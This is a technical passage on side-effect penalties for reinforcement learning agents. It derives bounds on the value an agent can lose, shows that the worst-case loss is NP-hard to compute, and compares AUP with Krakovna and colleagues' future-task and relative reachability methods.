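Reversible actions have a simpler limit, which needs neither features nor a metric. In an appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues consider two states, s and s′, each of which the agent can reach from the other with certainty within k steps. They prove that, for every reward between 0 and 1, the optimal values V of the two states satisfy

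|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose s′ is the more valuable state. An agent at s can travel to s′, and at worst it receives no reward on the way, so V(s) is at least γᵏ × V(s′). The two values therefore differ by at most (1 − γᵏ) × V(s′), which is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) because no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Limit with k = 5 | Limit with k = 100 |
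|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 | Almost 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 5.0 | 82.6 |

The limit never exceeds k, because the agent gives up at most 1 unit of reward per step of the journey. A patient agent has more total reward to lose, so it loses a smaller share of that total on a journey of fixed length.

To limit the loss from an action, the agent needs only a route from the state after the action to the state after the no-op. A route the other way limits gains. The loss is γ times the difference in value between the two states, because the agent reaches them one step later. The robot that has carried the vase aside can put it back in one step, so its loss is at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which equals the figure in the table of worst losses.

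Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves a related result for the average optimal value over a distribution of rewards, when two states can reach each other in one step.

Turner also gives a limit based on total variation. For each policy, it takes the total variation distance between the time spent in each state when starting from s and when starting from s′, and the limit is the largest such distance over all policies. This works well if every policy soon ends up in the same states from both starting points, but it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms or move between them in one step. Under the policy of always staying put, the two starting points never lead to the same room, so the limit is 100 when γ is 0.99. The return bound is 1, because an agent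 in the wrong room can walk to the other one.

### When the return is uncertain

The proposition requires a return that is certain by a fixed deadline, but its proof works with less. Let T be the number of steps the agent takes to reach the no-op's state after the action, and count γᵀ as zero if it never arrives. Krakovna and colleagues define the discounted reachability of a state as the largest expected value of γᵀ under any policy. Call this number ρ. The agent earns at least zero before it arrives and can then collect the full optimal value of the no-op's state. The state after the action is therefore worth at least ρ times as much as the no-op's state, so for every bounded reward

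loss ≤ γ × (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and each attempt to put the vase back takes one step and succeeds half the time. Success isn't guaranteed within any fixed number of steps, so the original proposition doesn't apply. But ρ is about 0.98, so the loss is at most 1.96. If a five-step return works 90% of the time and otherwise fails forever, ρ is about 0.86 and the maximum loss rises to 14.3, mostly because of the 10% chance of never getting back.

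The fraction (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ) is at most the expected time of any chosen route back. A similar limit is standard in reinforcement learning without discounting. If every state can reach every other, the relative values of two states differ by at most the world's diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states by the quickest route. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses this result to analyze a learning algorithm.

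If the action and the no-op have random outcomes, the designer can pair the outcomes, bound the loss for each pair, and average the bounds. Turner proves an inequality of this form for the average change in attainable utility, using independent pairs. Pairing outcomes that share chance events can give a tighter bound. For example, if it may rain whatever the agent does, the designer should compare rain after the action with rain after the no-op, because an agent in the rain can't return to a dry day.

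### One test for every bounded reward

The return bound is exact if the agent can stay in the no-op's state indefinitely. The reward that gives 1 for each step in that state and 0 elsewhere has value 1/(1 − γ) after the no-op and ρ/(1 − γ) after the action, so its loss equals the bound for the whole class. In a world that changes only when the agent acts, a designer can therefore find the worst loss over all bounded rewards by solving for this one reward.

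The return test works for every reward in the class because an agent that takes the route back can still do everything it could have done after waiting. No number of random rewards can guarantee protection for the whole class, because part of the distribution may be unprotected even when none of the sampled rewards shows a problem.

The test covers all rewards for one action, but the no-op leads to a different state each time the agent moves, so the agent needs a new target at almost every step. Turner and colleagues point out that the work of estimating reachability for every pair of states grows with the square of the number of states, making it impractical in a world as large as SafeLife.

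Using a single permanent target, such as the initial state, would take less computation. Turner and colleagues note that keeping it reachable would limit the loss for the correct reward, but that irreversible changes often make this impossible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the agent cannot restore the initial state. In their experiment, the penalty for losing access to that state was always at its maximum, so it did not help the agent choose between actions.

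### When there is no way back

After an irreversible action, ρ is zero and the limit on the difference in value is 1/(1 − γ). This limit is vacuous because no two values of a bounded reward can differ by more than that. Krakovna and colleagues call 1 − ρ unreachability, and they criticize it for reaching its maximum whether an agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

They tested this worst case as a penalty in a level much like Options, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back later, but it ends up on the other side of the box and so can't restore the exact original state. The penalty was therefore at its maximum for both this safe route and the harmful one, and the agent took the harmful one, pushing the box into a corner. Penalties that averaged over many states or rewards produced nearly perfect behavior in the same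 level. An exact worst case can therefore be less useful for choosing between actions than an average that guarantees less.

Fuel and clocks can make the test fail even when an action does little damage. A robot that has burned fuel can't return to a state with a fuller tank unless it can refuel. If the state includes the time of day, the robot can return to the same place but always arrives later, so ρ is zero for almost any action. The bound is then not exact, because the agent can't stay at one time of day. The true worst loss may be small.

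*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) offers a way to bound the loss when the state includes a clock, so the robot can never return to an earlier time. It studies worlds whose rewards and rules change over time, and compares an agent in a bad position with one in a good position. The first agent tries to catch up with the second by being in the same state at the same time, and their values differ by at most the expected time this takes. If the robot can catch up within five steps with any route it might have taken after the no-op, it loses at most 5 under any bounded reward.

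Catching up doesn't help with fuel, because the tank stays emptier than it would have been. A Lipschitz class can help if the metric treats a small difference in fuel as a small distance. Suppose the agent can copy any policy it could have followed after the no-op and, at every step, stay within a distance δ of where that policy would have taken it. The loss is then at most δ/(1 − γ). If the robot has used 0.1% of its tank and the metric counts this as a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.99. This bound holds only while the robot can keep copying. If it runs out of fuel just short of a charging station it would otherwise have reached, it can end up far from where it would have been, and the loss can be large.

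## Can the worst loss be computed?

In a finite world with known transition probabilities, a computer can quickly find the loss at any one reward, and the worst reward for any one policy. Finding the worst loss over all linear rewards is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method, such as the traveling salesman problem. The designer can still find lower and upper limits on the worst loss. Searching for harmful rewards gives a lower limit, and a computer can find some upper limits in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the world.

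### One reward, one policy, every reward

For a single reward, the designer solves two planning problems, one starting after the no-op and one starting after the action, and subtracts one optimal value from the other. Each problem is a linear program whose unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state.

Now suppose the designer fixes a policy instead of a reward. The agent could have followed this policy after the no-op, and its successor features are p. To find the reward for which losing this policy would be worst, the designer finds the point nearest to p that is still attainable after the action. The squared distance is convex and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program. *Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension* (König, 2014) shows that such a program can be solved in polynomial time.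 The worst reward points from the nearest attainable point towards p. Zahavy and colleagues use standard software to solve a similar convex problem to find the worst reward for a fixed list of policies.

Covering the whole class means maximizing this distance over every policy available after the no-op. A convex function is easy to minimize because every downhill path leads to the lowest value, but it can be hard to maximize because each corner of the set may be a separate peak. If a robot has enough charge to deliver to any subset of 30 places, its attainable set has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion.

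### Why the last step is hard

Mathematicians have studied this problem for polytopes, flat-sided shapes such as the square and the triangle in the battery example. König proves that the Hausdorff distance between two polytopes can be computed in polynomial time if the input lists the corners of both. If the input describes either shape by inequalities, the problem is NP-hard in general for ordinary distance, and becomes intractable even in fairly low dimensions. A decision process describes its attainable sets by equations and inequalities, and listing their corners can take exponentially long.

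Even checking whether the worst loss is zero means checking whether one attainable set lies inside another, which resembles a hard problem. Freund and Orlin (1985), in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems*, proved that checking containment is hard when inequalities describe the inner shape and a list of corners describes the outer one.

These theorems concern arbitrary polytopes, but a short argument shows that the worst loss is NP-hard to compute even in the special case of attainable sets. The argument uses maximum cut, the standard NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

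Any network with n points can be turned into a world with one feature for each link. Doing nothing sends the robot to one of n rooms at random, one room for each point. There it turns left or right, which assigns that room's point to the left or right group, and the episode ends. If a link joins points i and j, its feature is +1 when the robot turns left in room i and −1 when it turns right there. In room j the signs are reversed. All other feature values are zero, and there is no discounting.

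If the robot's policy puts i and j in the same group, the two contributions to their link's feature cancel. If it puts them in different groups, the expected total is 2/n or −2/n. The policy's successor features therefore have length

(2/n) × √(number of links between the groups)

The action leads to a dead end where every feature is zero, so its attainable set is the single point at the origin. For weights of length at most one, the worst loss is the greatest length any policy's successor features can have. Random choices can't increase it, because the greatest distance from the origin always occurs at a corner. Computing the worst loss therefore gives the maximum cut. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can run between the two groups, so the worst loss is (2/3) × √2, or about 0.94.

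The same argument works if each weight can independently take any value from −1 to 1, but not if the weights' absolute values must add up to at most 1, because the worst loss from a dead end can then be computed by solving only two planning problems per feature. König leaves the matching question open for general polytopes. The argument also requires as many features as the network has links, so a fast method might still exist for a fixed, small number of features.

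### Regret is a different problem

Research on uncertain rewards usually studies regret, or how much less a fixed policy earns than the best policy for the same reward. *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009) proves that when linear inequalities describe the possible rewards, deciding whether a policy's maximum regret is at least 1 is NP-complete.

In the proof, one first action loses exactly 1, whatever the reward. The other leads to n states, each offering two further actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 and add up to −1. This second option loses nothing only if one of the two rewards is 0 in every state, so each pair must be either (0, −1) or (−1, 0). The rewards then represent n yes-or-no choices, and the inequalities can encode a hard puzzle about them. Because the proof compares two first actions, it also applies to the worst loss if we call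 the first option the action and the second the no-op. It needs a reward class with specially chosen inequalities, so unlike the maximum cut argument, it doesn't cover the class of all weights of length at most one.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a finite list of decision processes. In the proof, each process corresponds to one clause of a logical formula, and a single policy has to satisfy every clause. This difficulty doesn't arise for loss, because the agent learns its reward before choosing a policy and can choose a different one for each reward. For a finite list of rewards, the designer can compute the worst loss by solving each reward separately.

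Xu also gives a shortcut that works for regret but not for loss. If the reward class has only a few corners, checking those is enough to find a fixed policy's maximum regret. Regret is the best attainable return, which is convex in the reward, minus the policy's own return, which is linear. Regret is therefore convex, so it is greatest at a corner. Loss is the difference between two convex functions, so its maximum can be anywhere in the class. In the drained battery example, with non-negative weights on X and Y that add up to 1, the loss is zero at both corners, where only X or only Y counts, but ½ at equal weights.

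### Exact answers in small worlds

The worst loss can still be computed exactly in small worlds, even though the problem is NP-hard. Oh and Kim give an efficient algorithm for listing the nondominated policies. It finds an optimal policy for one reward and works out the region of rewards for which that policy stays optimal. It then crosses each boundary of that region, solves for a reward on the other side, and repeats until it finds no new policies. The running time is linear in the number of policies listed and polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Checking every listed policy is practical when there are hundreds of them, but not when there are billions.

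A mixed-integer program avoids making the list. This is an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use one to find the maximum regret of a fixed policy, and a modified version finds the worst loss. It chooses the weights w, a policy for the agent to follow after the no-op, and two values for each state, U and V, that satisfy

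V(s) ≥ w · φ(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state), for every action a

U(s) ≤ w · φ(s) + γ × (expected U of the next state) + M × (1 − z(s, a)), for every action a

For each state, z is 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for the others. M is a number large enough to make the constraint irrelevant when z is 0. The constraints keep U at or below the value of the chosen policy and V at or above the optimal value. The program maximizes γ times the difference between U in the state after the no-op and V in the state after the action, which raises U to the policy's value and lowers V to the optimal value. If an outcome is random, the program uses expected values. With 100 states and five actions, it has 500 whole-number unknowns.

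A solver for such programs starts by allowing the z values to be fractions. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, M has to be about 20. Setting all five z values in a state to ⅕ then loosens each constraint on U by 16, although no value in this world can exceed 10. The first upper limit is therefore nearly useless, and it improves only as the solver divides the problem into cases and fixes more of the actions. However, the designer can stop the solver at any time and have a valid upper limit.

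Regan and Boutilier found that the exact calculation was practical only for small worlds. In their random worlds with five actions, the time needed to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret grew faster than the number of states. They then made the program easier by letting its whole-number variables take fractional values, and solved exactly for the reward it selected. The error in the smallest maximum regret was well under 10% on average, and each calculation took less than three seconds in a problem with 90 states and 10 actions. Because this shortcut can miss the worst reward, it gives only a lower limit on the maximum regret, and a small average error in random worlds doesn't guarantee a small error in another world.

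### Searching for a harmful reward

The two easy problems also combine into a search. It starts with any reward and finds the best policy for it after the no-op. It then finds the point attainable after the action that is nearest to that policy's successor features. The direction between the two becomes the next reward, and the steps repeat. Regan and Boutilier tried a similar alternation for regret.

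The loss never falls from one round to the next, because the distance from the policy to the nearest attainable point is at least the loss at the old reward, and the loss at the new reward is at least that distance. In the battery example, the search starts from the weights (0.8, 0.6), where the loss is 0.6. It finds the policy of making both deliveries, then moves to equal weights, reaching the worst loss of 0.707 in one round.

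But if the search starts with the reward for X alone, delivering only to X is an optimal policy, and the drained battery still allows it, so the distance is zero and the search stops without finding any harm. Any positive loss the search finds is real, but a result of zero doesn't rule out a loss for other rewards in the class.

### An upper limit from pairing policies

One way to get an upper limit on the worst loss is to pair each policy available after the no-op with a policy available after the action. For any reward of length at most one, the loss can't exceed the greatest distance between the successor features of two paired policies.

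For the drained battery, the designer can pair each plan with one that makes half as many deliveries on average. A plan to deliver to both places is then paired with a plan to deliver to one of them, chosen by coin toss, and these two plans are 0.707 apart. All other pairs are closer together, so the limit is exactly the worst loss. The designer has proved this with a single pairing rule, without checking any rewards.

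*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives a linear program that computes an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between shapes like these, which are images of simpler polytopes under a linear map. The same approach can search for a good pairing rule if each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, plus a constant. For ordinary distance, the program has to replace the round ball of weights with a polytope. The bound can also be loose, because the same simple rule has to work for every policy. In the world with 500 state-action pairs, the rule has 500 × 500 = 250,000 coefficients, so the program can take a long time to solve even though its running time is polynomial.

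### An upper limit from distances between states

A different approach compares states instead of policies, and its bound covers every Lipschitz reward as well as every linear one. It adapts the distance from *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, but lets the agent respond to each action in one state with whichever action suits it best in the other. Let d(x, y) be the distance between the features of states x and y. Define

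D(x→y) = d(x, y) + γ × max over actions a in x of [min over actions b in y of T(a, b)]

Here T(a, b) is the least cost of turning the distribution of next states after a into the distribution after b, where moving probability from u to v costs D(u→v) per unit. This is the Wasserstein distance, except that D(u→v) can differ from D(v→u), because an agent may be able to get from u to v but not back.

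For every Lipschitz reward, the optimal value of x exceeds the optimal value of y by at most D(x→y). The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, all values and distances are zero. Suppose the claim holds with k steps left, and consider k + 1. Let a be the agent's best action in x. In y, the agent can take the action b that best matches a.

- The immediate rewards differ by at most d(x, y), by the definition of a Lipschitz reward.
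- Pair the possible next states in the cheapest way. By the induction hypothesis, the values in each pair differ by at most the pair's cost, so the expected values differ by at most T(a, b).

The first amount plus γ times the second is at most D(x→y) for k + 1 steps. As the number of steps grows, discounting makes the values and distances converge, so the claim also holds in the limit.

The loss from an action is then at most γ times the smallest average D over all ways of moving probability from the states after the no-op to the states after the action. If both outcomes are certain, this bound is γ × D from the state after the no-op to the state after the action.

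In the example of the vase and the door, the robot can only wait once it has broken the vase. The hardest option for it to match is waiting at the start, which would have left the vase whole and the door closed. The two resulting states are √2 apart at every step, so D = √2 + 0.9 × D, which gives D = 14.1. The loss is at most 0.9 × 14.1, or 12.7.

Carrying the vase aside causes a much smaller loss, because the robot can put the vase back and break it a step later. The two paths differ by √2 for one step, which is discounted twice, so the loss is at most 0.81 × √2, or about 1.1.

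The table compares these limits with the true worst linear losses. It also includes the drained battery and an action that shifts a blinking light by one step, so the light is on whenever it would have been off.

| Action | Worst linear loss | Upper limit from state distances |
|---|---|---|
| Push the door at once | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Carry the vase aside | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Push the door after moving the vase | 9 | 9 |
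| Drain the battery | 0.71 | 1 |
| Shift the blinking light | 0.47 | 9 |

The light has one feature, which is 1 when the light is on. At every step, its state differs by 1 from what it would have been, and the distance is the discounted sum of these differences, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. But a reward that favors the light being on gains at every other step and loses at the steps between, so the true difference in value is at most 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53. The calculation in effect uses a reward for light at one step and a reward for darkness at the next, although no single reward in the class does both.

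Regan and Boutilier gave the same reason for not calculating regret one stage at a time: an imaginary opponent could then choose a new reward at every stage. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that stage-by-stage calculation is exact for regret when the uncertainties are independent. When the uncertainties are linked, the paper's method plans over several steps at once, which takes more computation but gives better solutions. Linear rewards are linked because the same weights apply in every state. Grouping the blinking light's steps in pairs, with one reward for both steps, lowers its limit from 9 to the exact value, 0.47.

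The battery's limit is also loose because the calculation has to fix a matching action before the reward is known. Whichever delivery the robot matches first, it misses the other, for a loss of 1. An agent that knew its reward would choose the more valuable delivery.

For a fixed discount factor, these distances can be calculated in polynomial time. With 100 states and five actions, each round requires solving 247,500 small transport problems, one for each of the 25 action pairs at each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of different states. The designer should start with a distance that is certainly too large, such as the greatest feature distance divided by 1 − γ, because every later round then also gives a valid upper limit. Starting from zero would approach the answer from below, so stopping early could lead the designer to certify a harmful action as safe.

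### When the agent has to learn the model

All these calculations assume the designer knows the transition probabilities. If the agent has to estimate them, covering every reward takes more data than covering a fixed list of rewards.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If a value function chosen before the data is collected is 1 in half of the states and 0 in the rest, the agent's estimate of its mean will typically be off by about 0.004. If the half is instead chosen after seeing the data, by picking the states that came up more often than expected, the errors all add up in the same direction and total about 0.04. Reducing that total to 0.004 would take 100 times as many trials, an extra factor equal to the number of states.

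Theorems about exploration contain the same factor. In reward-free exploration, an agent explores before it receives any reward, then must find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward arrives. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that the number of episodes needed to cover every reward grows with S² × A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that for N rewards fixed in advance, a number of episodes that grows with S × A × log N is enough. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) achieved the best possible dependence on S and A in both cases with one algorithm, described in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. With 100 states, covering every reward can therefore take about 100 times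 as much data as covering a short list.

For linear rewards, the logarithm limits how much data the net needs. The net for ten features could need up to 17 trillion rewards, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 30, compared with 3.4 for a list of 30 rewards. By this measure, the net needs about nine times as much data as the list. Solving 17 trillion rewards is still impractical, so computation is a greater obstacle here than data.

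These theorems assume that the agent can restart after every episode. The agent has to break some vases to learn what it could still do afterward, so the designer needs either a simulator or inexpensive vases for training.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to provide similar coverage in worlds too large for tables. A neural network trains on experience without rewards and then produces a policy for a new reward without further training. The agents in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* work this way. If the network learned exact successor features of an optimal policy for every weight vector, its guarantee would cover the worst linear reward. In practice, training reduces the average error over sampled weight vectors and experiences, and researchers usually report average scores on a set of test tasks. Neither average limits the error at the worst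 reward. With ten delivery places, only one direction in 1,024 has all positive weights, so a network could be badly wrong about every such reward and still be accurate on average.

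## How does the future-task method's choice of tasks compare?

The designer of an AUP agent draws arbitrary rewards and hopes that damage will change how well the agent can earn them. Krakovna and colleagues started from the idea that damage can matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their future-task method rewards an agent for staying able to complete a later task, so the designer has to decide which later tasks are possible and how likely each one is. They chose the simplest option, in which a later task asks the agent to reach one particular state and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

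### A later task and a reference agent

Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The task ends with probability 1 − γ, and the agent then starts the future task from its current state. Reaching a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ, and an unreachable goal is worth 0.

Rewarding the agent for the average of these values works badly in a world that changes by itself. In the conveyor belt level, the agent took the sushi away from the customer because some possible goals require uneaten sushi. Adjusting the probabilities of the goals would seldom prevent this. Suppose the world moves from one state to another if the agent does nothing, and can never move back. With γ at 0.99, the agent has an incentive to keep the world in the first state unless the second is at least 100 times as likely to be the later goal.

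The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents pursue the later goal, and the real one gets credit only when both have arrived. If s is the real agent's state and s′ the reference agent's, the auxiliary reward is

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Here F(i) is the probability of goal i, which is 1 divided by the number of states, and Nᵢ is the number of steps an agent needs to reach that goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. The weight β corresponds to AUP's λ, and the researchers set it to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task.

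In a deterministic world, the credit for a goal depends on whichever of the two agents takes longer to reach it. Suppose a goal is five steps from the reference agent. A real agent only three steps away still gets γ⁵, so it gains nothing by being closer. A real agent eight steps away gets γ⁸, which at γ = 0.99 is about 0.03 less. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no policy collects more auxiliary reward than doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to touch the sushi.

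The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. For example, a person who walks into the room might knock over a vase 10% of the time. If the outcomes for the real and reference agents are independent, the vase breaks only for the real agent 9% of the time, and the real agent then appears to have done damage even though neither agent acted. The comparison should use the same random outcomes for both agents, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to arrange that outside a simulator.

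The reference agent also differs from AUP's no-op, which replaces only the latest action. Suppose a robot opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door again. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a comparison that starts from the latest step gives the robot no reason to shut the door. A reference agent that never left the house would still have an intact vase. However, the longer comparison can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which is the failure that the Offset level tests for.

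### Counting the states that an action closes off

In deterministic worlds, the future-task method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. Relative reachability is the average, over all states, of how much harder each state has become to reach:

(1/S) × Σᵢ max(0, γ^Nᵢ(s′) − γ^Nᵢ(s))

where S is the number of states. Each term equals γ^Nᵢ(s′) minus the credit that the future-task method gives for the same goal. Since the real agent can't influence the reference agent, it minimizes this penalty by maximizing that credit.

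Relative reachability is also close to a version of AUP that gives every state its own auxiliary reward, equal to 1 on arrival in that state and 0 elsewhere, and counts only decreases in value. This version needs as many auxiliary rewards as there are states, but it doesn't need to sample them at random.

The researchers designed the measure to distinguish small damage from large damage, which the plain reversibility test can't do. In their example, a world with two vases has four states, and breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of ½. But the penalty saturates quickly as more vases break. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, however many vases there are, so breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, ignoring discounting. With a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one, 0.999 for breaking ten and almost exactly 1 for breaking all of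 them. An agent that has already broken ten therefore adds less than 0.001 to its penalty by breaking the other ninety.

### Exact values and learned ones

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid levels. In Vase and Box, the fastest route to the goal breaks a vase or pushes a box into a corner. In the two Soko-coin levels, boxes stand between the agent and some coins, and the fastest way to the coins leaves the boxes stuck. The researchers compared exact values for the later tasks with estimates from a neural network, and counted side effects per episode.

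| Level | No auxiliary reward | Reward for reversibility | Future tasks, exact values | Future tasks, learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin, two boxes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin, three boxes | 3 | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

The agent avoided every side effect with exact values, but with learned values it still caused about a quarter as many as the ordinary agent in the two-box level and a third as many in the three-box level. The reference agent worked as intended in both versions, reducing interference in the sushi level from once per episode to zero with exact values and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode with learned ones.

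Learning errors probably explain much, but not necessarily all, of the gap between the last two columns. The network summarized each state in five numbers and was trained on goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited. The learning agents also used a lower discount factor, 0.95 instead of 0.99, and the researchers accepted values of β at which those agents earned only 90% of the task reward.

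The future-task agents approximated the average over all states with a sample of ten goals, fewer than AUP's 30 rewards. But in the algorithm as printed, the agent draws new goals at every step, so its estimates settle near the full average over tens of thousands of episodes. An AUP agent trains against one fixed sample and can exploit what that sample leaves out. Each agent with exact values ended up with the policy that is optimal for its auxiliary reward.

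### Do complicated tasks break down into goals?

A reward for reaching one state is much simpler than most things people want. Krakovna and colleagues expect such rewards to be enough, because "more complex future tasks can often be decomposed into such simple tasks". They point out that if an agent avoids breaking two vases, it can also do a task that involves both.

Whether this works depends on how much a goal specifies. The robot with the drained battery could still deliver to X or to Y but not to both, so the goals "X has its parcel" and "Y has its parcel" would each show no loss. But a goal in the future-task method is a complete state, and one of the four delivery states is "both have their parcels". The robot can no longer reach that state, so the average over all goals reflects the damage. The unreachable state's share of the average shrinks quickly as the task grows. With ten places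 and charge for nine deliveries, the robot loses one delivery state in 1,024, and a sample of ten goals misses it 99% of the time. In a world too large to specify complete states, a designer would have to use partial descriptions, and goals like "X has its parcel" would again miss the damage.

Tasks that accept any of several goals are easier, at least when there are no chance events. An agent that wants to reach A or B heads for whichever is better, so it can't lose more on the combined task than on the worse affected of the two goals. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this kind of structure to let an agent combine the values of tasks it has learned into the exact value of a new task defined with "and", "or" and "not". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that two learned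 tasks are enough for every such combination, provided the world is deterministic and the tasks differ only in which final states earn the higher of two rewards.

When outcomes depend on chance, the decomposition can fail completely. Suppose that after the no-op a robot has one chute, which drops a parcel at A or B with equal probability. After the action it has two chutes to choose from instead. One delivers to A half the time and otherwise drops the parcel into a pit, and the other does the same for B. The robot can deliver to A with probability ½ in either case, and likewise to B, so neither goal shows a loss. But a customer who would accept the parcel at either place is certain to get it after the no-op, and gets it only half the time after the action.

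Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that in some random worlds, every possible set of acceptable goals has a different best action, so with ten goals there are 1,023 distinct problems and no short list of solved ones covers them. They also tested combined policies in a grid of 16 rooms where the agent slipped at random. The policies stayed close to optimal when slips were rare and got further from it as slips became more common.

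### What the full average guarantees

The most important goal on the list is the reference agent's own state s′, because the return bound applies to any agent that can get back to it.

This turns the average into a guarantee for all bounded rewards. Let L be the full average loss over the goals, as relative reachability measures it, and let ρ be the discounted reachability of s′ from the agent's state. The reference agent is already at s′, so the loss for that goal is 1 − ρ. No term in the average is negative, so this one term is at most the whole sum, S × L. The return bound limits the difference in value between the two states to (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). For every reward between 0 and 1, therefore,

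loss ≤ S × L / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 100. In a world with 1,000 states, an average loss of 0.0001 then guarantees that no reward has lost more than 10. An average loss of 0.001 guarantees nothing, because it gives a limit of 100, which no loss could exceed anyway. In a world with a million states, the average loss would have to be as low as 0.0000001 to guarantee the limit of 10.

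This formula can't be improved using the average alone. An average loss of 0.001 may mean that 100 nearby goals are each one step further away, which is harmless. It may also mean that the agent can never again enter s′ but can reach the other 999 states as easily as before. If the reference agent could have stayed in s′ forever, an agent rewarded for being there has lost all the reward it could have earned.

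The formula can also fail to show that a plainly safe action is safe. Suppose the agent is one step from where it would have been and can step back at any time, so no reward has lost more than 1. If this puts half of the 1,000 goals 21 steps away instead of 20, the average loss is about 0.004 and the limit is roughly 400. The designer would do much better to look at the term for s′ and ignore the other 999.

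Another remedy is to change the task distribution. If tasks are drawn with probabilities F, 1/F(s′) replaces the number of states in the formula. If the reference agent's state, s′, gets half of the probability and the other half is spread evenly over all states, an average loss of 0.001 limits every loss to about 0.2. Because of the evenly spread half, the agent would still distinguish between irreversible actions, whereas an agent rewarded only for reversibility treats them all alike. If the designer instead samples ten goals at random out of 1,000, the sample includes s′ only 1% of the time, so the designer should add s′ to every sample.

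### Two distributions over the same 1,000 states

The future-task method and AUP both average over a distribution of rewards, but they can penalize the same damage very differently because their distributions differ. One example is a world with 1,000 states in which the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. As γ approaches 1, the first step stops mattering, and the most the agent can earn per step is the highest reward among the states it can still reach.

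If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, as in AUP's small grid levels, the expected highest of n numbers is n/(n + 1). *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses the first two cases, ½ for one state and ⅔ for two. The expected highest reward is 0.9990 for 1,000 states and 0.9980 for 500. An action that permanently cuts the agent off from half of 1,000 states therefore lowers the highest reward it can reach by only about 0.001 on average. If the reward is instead 1 in a single goal state and 0 elsewhere, the same action makes the goal unreachable half the time, which lowers the highest reachable reward from 1 to 0.

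| States closed | Average loss per step, random reward in every state | Average loss per step, one random goal | Worst loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 990 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 999 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 |

Losing the missing states barely changes the value attainable under a random reward, because another state is nearly always almost as good. When the action closes 500 states, half of the random rewards lose their best state, but the best remaining one is worth only about 0.002 less. About 15 of AUP's 30 rewards would be affected this way, and each loss would be far too small to outweigh even a modest task reward or the errors of a learned Q-value. Overman and Bayati describe AUP as based on the idea that actions with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably have large effects on the true one. A guarantee needs the converse,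 that actions with large effects on the true objective also have large effects on many auxiliary ones, which is far from true in this example.

Single goals are much better than random rewards at detecting large losses of options, but they are no more likely to reveal a small one. When an action closes one state, ten random goals all miss it 99% of the time, and 30 random rewards all have their best state elsewhere 97% of the time. An agent that draws new goals at every step will eventually notice the closed state, but it learns a penalty of only 0.001.

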